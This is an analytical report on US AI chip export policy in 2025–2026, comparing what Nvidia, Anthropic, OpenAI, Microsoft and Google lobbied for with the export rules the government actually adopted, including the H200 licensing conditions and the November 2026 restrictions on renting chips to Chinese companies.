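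Nvidia lobbied hard against the bill, and investingLive put its spending at $3.5 million for the year. Nvidia said that it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world and that the bill addressed a problem that did not exist. If so, it should have been able to certify fairly easily that no American buyer was waiting. Its opposition may mean that some buyers were waiting, as its own warnings about tight supply suggest. Nvidia also had reason to fear delays to each sale, and it argued that the bill could lead to tighter export restrictions.

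Google would have gained priority in buying Nvidia chips, but it needed them less than Microsoft did. Google also designs its own chips, and if it began selling them abroad, it might have had to give American buyers priority. These mixed interests may explain its silence, though it could have had other reasons.

Congress left the GAIN AI Act out of the final defence bill in December 2025.

### Anthropic and Gulf money

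In July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told employees that the company would seek investment from the Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich "dictators", which he called a real downside, according to WIRED's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments After All*. He wrote that it was hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success.

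Amodei distinguished between taking a government's money and giving it control of AI infrastructure. An investor with a small stake gets a financial return but no computing power, whereas a government that had the chips could use AI for military power or as leverage over democracies. For that reason, he still opposed H20 sales to China and large training clusters in the Gulf.

The distinction is reasonable, but investors who may take part in later funding rounds have influence even if they never make a demand. Amodei himself conceded that Gulf money would give an authoritarian government "some soft power" over Anthropic.

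MGX joined Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026 and its $65 billion round in May, which valued the company at $965 billion, according to The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026). The Intercept thought MGX's stake was probably small. It also found signs in internet records that MGX and G42 had set up access to Anthropic's products for their staff.

Anthropic's position on China did not soften. Its *2028* paper, published two weeks before the company announced the second round, asked for still tighter controls. This is a weak test of whether Emirati investment influenced its position, because the Emirates had little reason to care whether China could buy Nvidia's chips. Emirati investors had much more interest in how many chips the United States would allow into the Gulf.

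Anthropic became less strict on that question between April 2025, when it defended the country caps, and December, when its head of national security, Chhabra, testified. In July, Amodei still opposed large training clusters in the Gulf. In a January 2026 essay, he described large data centres in less democratic countries as a risk, because their governments could seize them, but one that worried him less than China did.

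The timing is consistent with Gulf money having influenced Anthropic, but there is also an innocent explanation. The Trump administration had abandoned the caps and approved large projects in the Gulf before Anthropic received any money from MGX, so the company may have stopped arguing for a policy the administration had already rejected. The evidence does not show which explanation is right.

### Anthropic after Nvidia and Microsoft invested

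On 18 November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft's Azure, running on Nvidia's chips.

Nvidia often invests in its customers. In fiscal 2026 it put $17.5 billion into private companies and infrastructure funds. It told shareholders that the recipients included AI developers that buy its chips directly or through cloud companies. Some of the money can return to Nvidia as revenue, so the company had reason to invest in Anthropic even though the two disagreed about chip exports to China.

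Anthropic kept campaigning against Nvidia's chip sales to China after Nvidia became its investor and supplier, which a company trying to please Nvidia would not have done. Two weeks after the deal, Chhabra asked the Senate to oppose exports of H200-class chips to China, and said that loosening the controls could eventually look as foolish as admitting China to the World Trade Organization. In January 2026, Amodei compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

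Huang estimated that the Chinese market could be worth $50 billion a year to Nvidia. Nvidia had agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, a fifth of that amount. Anthropic was asking the government to keep Nvidia out of most of the Chinese market.

This is good evidence that Anthropic did not choose its position on China out of deference to investors. But Nvidia's influence was limited because Anthropic could also use chips designed by Google and Amazon. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to oppose the sales, since H200s in China would strengthen its competitors. The episode cannot show whether Anthropic cared more about those competitors or about security.

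### How the companies answered the charge of self-interest

In June 2025, Huang said Amodei believed AI was so dangerous that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei answered this version of the charge in a podcast interview the following month, calling it an "outrageous lie" and denying he had ever said anything like it. Fortune (2025) described the interview as an escalation of his dispute with Nvidia. Amodei had already written in January that export controls on chips were not a way to avoid competing with China, because American companies would still have to build better models.

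He was more dismissive of criticism over Gulf money, and in his message to staff he treated accusations of hypocrisy as a communications problem caused by commentators who did not understand the issues. Anthropic declined to comment when The Intercept asked about MGX.

Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that he generally agreed with Anthropic about restricting chip exports, but thought its talk of democracy was a cynical way to discourage regulation at home. The Gulf investment is some grounds for calling that talk cynical, but Anthropic's public support for California's 2025 law on the safety of advanced AI models counts against the claim that it wanted to discourage regulation.

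Nvidia and Microsoft mostly claimed that their interests were also the country's. Nvidia's Jensen Huang pointed to software developers, and Microsoft's Brad Smith to American factory jobs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was the most candid, since he told the Senate without being asked that his advice partly served his own company.

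## What the government adopted, compared with what each company asked

The Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule two days before companies had to comply with it, but took another 18 months to remove it from the regulations. It blocked Nvidia from selling the H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed that decision that summer. In November 2026 it restricted renting chips to Chinese companies abroad.

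### How the Diffusion Rule ended

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. According to the law firm O'Melveny, BIS cited industry concerns that the rule was suppressing innovation, restricting access to foreign markets and damaging diplomacy with the Middle East, South Asia and Europe. BIS promised a formal notice and a replacement, but the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) noted that the agency did not say when the replacement would come or what it would contain.

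Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists three guidance documents that BIS issued the same day. One advised companies how to avoid selling to buyers who would divert chips. Another warned that existing controls on weapons and military intelligence could apply to chips used to train AI models, including chips a foreign cloud provider rented to a Chinese customer.

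The third applied General Prohibition 10 to advanced Chinese chips. This export rule forbids anyone to buy, sell or use an item knowing that it is connected to a violation. BIS reasoned that Huawei had probably used American software or technology unlawfully to develop or make certain Ascend chips. O'Melveny explained that a company using those chips anywhere in the world would therefore be likely to break American law.

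In March, OpenAI had asked for coordinated global bans on AI infrastructure aligned with the Chinese Communist Party. The guidance partly met this request, but it relied on the threat of American penalties, whereas OpenAI wanted allies to agree to the bans. The industry had predicted that foreign buyers would replace Nvidia's chips with Huawei's, and the guidance gave them another reason not to.

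Nvidia welcomed the end of the rule, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, praised the decision in Taipei the following week. OpenAI's Sam Altman had told the Senate on 8 May that he was glad to see the rule go. At the same hearing, Microsoft's Brad Smith had asked the government to drop the caps but keep the security controls. It is unclear how Google or Anthropic responded to the announcement.

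BIS had stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule without repealing it, which left exporters unsure which older requirements still applied, including the 2023 requirement for a licence to send advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. For a year, a seller had some room to doubt whether sales to a Saudi subsidiary of Alibaba, for example, needed a licence. Crowell & Moring (2026) traced the ambiguity to the way BIS had rolled back the rule. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that the 2023 requirement remained fully in force, according to Greenberg Traurig (2026).

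The Commerce Department drafted a replacement. On 26 February 2026, a government website listed the draft, called "AI Action Plan Implementation", as under review. It would have restricted AI chip exports to anywhere in the world without American approval, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The department withdrew it on 13 March. Reuters' *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* quoted an official as saying that it "was always a draft and remains a draft".

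The draft would have revived the worldwide licensing that Anthropic had defended and Nvidia had opposed. Neither outlet gives a reason for the withdrawal. Three days later, the department invited groups of American companies to propose packages of chips, data centres, models and applications for export, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). That was much closer to what OpenAI and Microsoft had asked for.

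BIS repealed most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, in the same interim final rule that restricted rented chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the repeal included the controls on model weights. Anthropic had asked for limits on some weights, while OpenAI had doubted there should be any.

### What the AI Action Plan recommended on chips

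The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. It called keeping advanced computing from foreign adversaries "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security". It recommended that the government:

- explore using features that reveal a chip's location, to check that chips have not reached countries of concern
- have the Commerce Department work with intelligence agencies on enforcement, and check more buyers in countries with a high risk of diversion
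- control more of the components used in chipmaking machines
- press allies to adopt matching controls
- export complete packages of American AI to friendly countries

OpenAI had suggested location features to the White House in March, and Anthropic and Google had asked for stronger enforcement. The plan gave officials more to monitor but could not appropriate money for the work, and its recommendations did not bind exporters until BIS wrote them into rules. It proposed no country caps and did not mention the H20, although the administration had agreed the week before to let Nvidia resume selling that chip in China.

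Anthropic published its response the day the plan came out. The company said many of the recommendations reflected its own submission, and praised those on electricity, data centre permits and security research. On exports, it strongly agreed with the principle of denying adversaries computing power but objected to the H20 decision.

Anthropic had changed its argument for controlling the H20 slightly since March, when it stressed the chip's value for training. It now emphasised the chip's value for running finished models, because the newest models gave better answers when they did more computing on each question. It conceded that Huawei made chips with more raw computing power, but said no Chinese-made chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth. It added that Huawei could not make enough chips, so the H20 would help fill a serious shortage.

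The argument was sound on the technical point and more careful than Anthropic's earlier claim that controls had prevented significant advances in rival countries. Anthropic was less convincing when it called H20 controls "consistent with" the plan's recommendations, because a general principle of denial doesn't determine which chips to deny, and the administration had just applied that principle differently.

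### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025, the government required a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip, as Anthropic had asked. In July, Nvidia announced that officials had assured it they would grant licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to trade talks over rare earths, minerals that American manufacturers buy mainly from China. The government issued the first licences in August, and Trump said it would take 15 per cent of the revenue from these sales.

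On 8 December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200, with 25 per cent going to the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security put this into effect on 15 January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200, at about 15,800 and 4,800, is well within both limits. AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900 and 6,000, only just qualifies. A processor from Nvidia's newer GB200, at about 40,000 TPP, exceeds the processing limit.

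Anthropic had complained in March 2025 that BIS judged chips without considering their memory speed. BIS now considered it, but set the limit high enough to allow the H200.

To qualify for case-by-case review, an exporter must certify several things, including that:

- the sale will not delay any order from an American customer, or take factory capacity from equally or more advanced chips for the United States
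- the total computing power of that product sent to China and Macau will be no more than half of what American customers have received
- the buyer will screen its own customers, and neither the Chinese military nor organisations on the Entity List will get remote access
- an independent American laboratory will test samples from every shipment in the United States

The testing requirement also helped the government collect its share, because chips made in Taiwan now had to pass through the United States on their way to China. Trump had imposed a 25 per cent tariff on such imports the day before the rule took effect.

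The volume limit is generous. If Nvidia had shipped one million H200s to American customers, it could have applied to send China 500,000, or 7.9 billion TPP. That is ten times what the Diffusion Rule's ordinary cap would have allowed Poland over three years. But BIS can refuse any application, and few chips have been sold so far. In August 2026 Nvidia still excluded Chinese data centre sales from its forecast.

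The condition about American orders closely resembles the GAIN AI Act, which Congress had left out of the defence bill a month earlier. Microsoft and Anthropic had backed the act, and Nvidia had opposed it. Nvidia got permission to apply for H200 sales, which Anthropic wanted to stop, subject to this condition.

The new policy also treats Chinese buyers more favourably at home than abroad. If Alibaba wants H200s for a data centre in China, BIS will consider each application, but it still presumes that it will refuse if the data centre is in Saudi Arabia.

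### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

BIS reaffirmed in 2014 that renting out computing power is not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The interim final rule narrows that position considerably.

An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS adds together data centres networked to work as one. The requirement also applies if an operator starts serving such customers after the chips arrive.

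Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s, or four of Nvidia's 72-processor GB200 systems. At the running speed assumed earlier, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that Heim and Egan proposed in 2023 for checks on cloud customers. The new limit therefore covers far more than the largest training runs. A Chinese company could still try to rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected providers, but training one large model that way would be hard.

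The licence requirement applies to sending chips abroad or transferring them within a foreign country. It therefore appears not to cover chips in data centres in the United States, so it does less than Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra asked for in December 2025, when he urged the government to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they could not buy. It goes well beyond what Microsoft wanted in 2024. Microsoft had opposed a blanket ban. A licence requirement is not a ban, but this one covers every large Chinese customer, with or without military ties.

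BIS also restored the licence requirements of the 2023 controls and extended them to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt in those five countries, as long as the exporter reports the sale. A Singaporean cloud company ordering 1,000 H100s now probably needs a licence, which the Diffusion Rule would not have required, while Microsoft or Google could install the same chips in Singapore without one. Google had complained to the White House that the Biden rules put American cloud providers at a disadvantage, and this exemption gives them an advantage.

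Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Comments are due on 19 January. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the claims in the rule about the legality of earlier rentals are contestable.

Nvidia had begun to restrict this business before the rule appeared. In early November it reportedly told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). A provider with revenue of $1 billion could therefore have earned up to $490 million from Chinese customers. The government's rule was far stricter, since renting out 760 H100s at $2 an hour brings in about $13 million a year. Nvidia then warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits,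 according to *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026).

### Requests and decisions side by side

In the table below, a dash means that no public request is on record, which does not prove that the company had no view.

| | Country caps | Security conditions | Sales to China | Remote access | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Keep, with a way to qualify for more chips | Keep, and add agreements with high-risk countries | Block the H20 and H200 | Stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips | More money for BIS and a lower no-licence threshold |
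| **OpenAI** | Abolish | Extensive conditions for data centres | Possibly control more chips | No dealings with Chinese military or intelligence services | Develop chip features that help prevent diversion |
| **Microsoft** | Abolish | Keep | Give American buyers priority | No blanket ban in 2024; keep limits on adversaries in 2025 | More resources for the Commerce Department |
| **Google** | No specific request | Lighter burdens on American cloud providers | — | — | More resources for BIS and AI tools to detect smuggling |
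| **Nvidia** | Drop the whole rule | Drop the whole rule | Allow | — | — |
| **Adopted** | Never enforced; repealed in November 2026 | No worldwide standard; security checks for H200 sales to China | H20 blocked, then allowed; H200 case by case | Licence needed above 12 million TPP | Guidance on diversion, plans for more monitoring, licences for five more countries |

Nvidia's requests matched the government's 2025 decisions more closely than the other companies' did. The match was weaker by the end of 2026, because some of Nvidia's foreign customers needed licences again and China had bought few of the chips Nvidia was allowed to sell it. Anthropic's record is nearly the reverse, because the government first decided against it on the caps, the H20 and the H200, and later restricted rented chips.

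The administration dropped the caps, as Microsoft and OpenAI had wanted. Both companies had proposed security standards for data centres as a replacement, but the administration did not adopt a worldwide standard. The companies could therefore build abroad more freely than under their own proposals.

### Why a match does not show influence

BIS cited industry's concerns when it dropped the Diffusion Rule, but those concerns may have persuaded officials or only supported a decision they had already made. Trump had his own reasons to abandon a Biden rule, and he arrived in Saudi Arabia on the day BIS made its announcement. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates both wanted far more chips than the rule would have allowed. Morrison Foerster mentions protests from American partners and allies as well as from industry.

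OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and the main trade associations all opposed the caps, which makes it harder to tell which of them, if any, influenced the administration. On sales to China, the government also wanted things that none of the five companies had publicly requested, including rare earths and a share of the revenue.

Huang met Trump at the White House a few days before the H20 reversal, but there is no public transcript, and the timing of such a meeting can easily mislead. On 9 April 2025, NPR reported that the administration had dropped its plan to restrict the H20 after Huang attended a dinner at Trump's club in Florida. The government told Nvidia the same day that it needed a licence to export the chip.

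Anthropic's apparent success with the November 2026 rule is hard to interpret because the rule has an unusual origin. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI), published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

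The rule also came days after Huang resigned over reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with a suspected Chinese spy, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026). Huang disputes that the person was a Chinese agent, and Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. But the scandal explains the rule's timing better than its content, because lawyers had been expecting a rule on remote access, and Nvidia was already limiting its customers' Chinese business before Huang resigned.

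Failed requests are easier to interpret than successful ones. Anthropic's testimony did not stop the H200 decision six days later, and the government restricted the H20 in April 2025 despite Nvidia's access to Trump.
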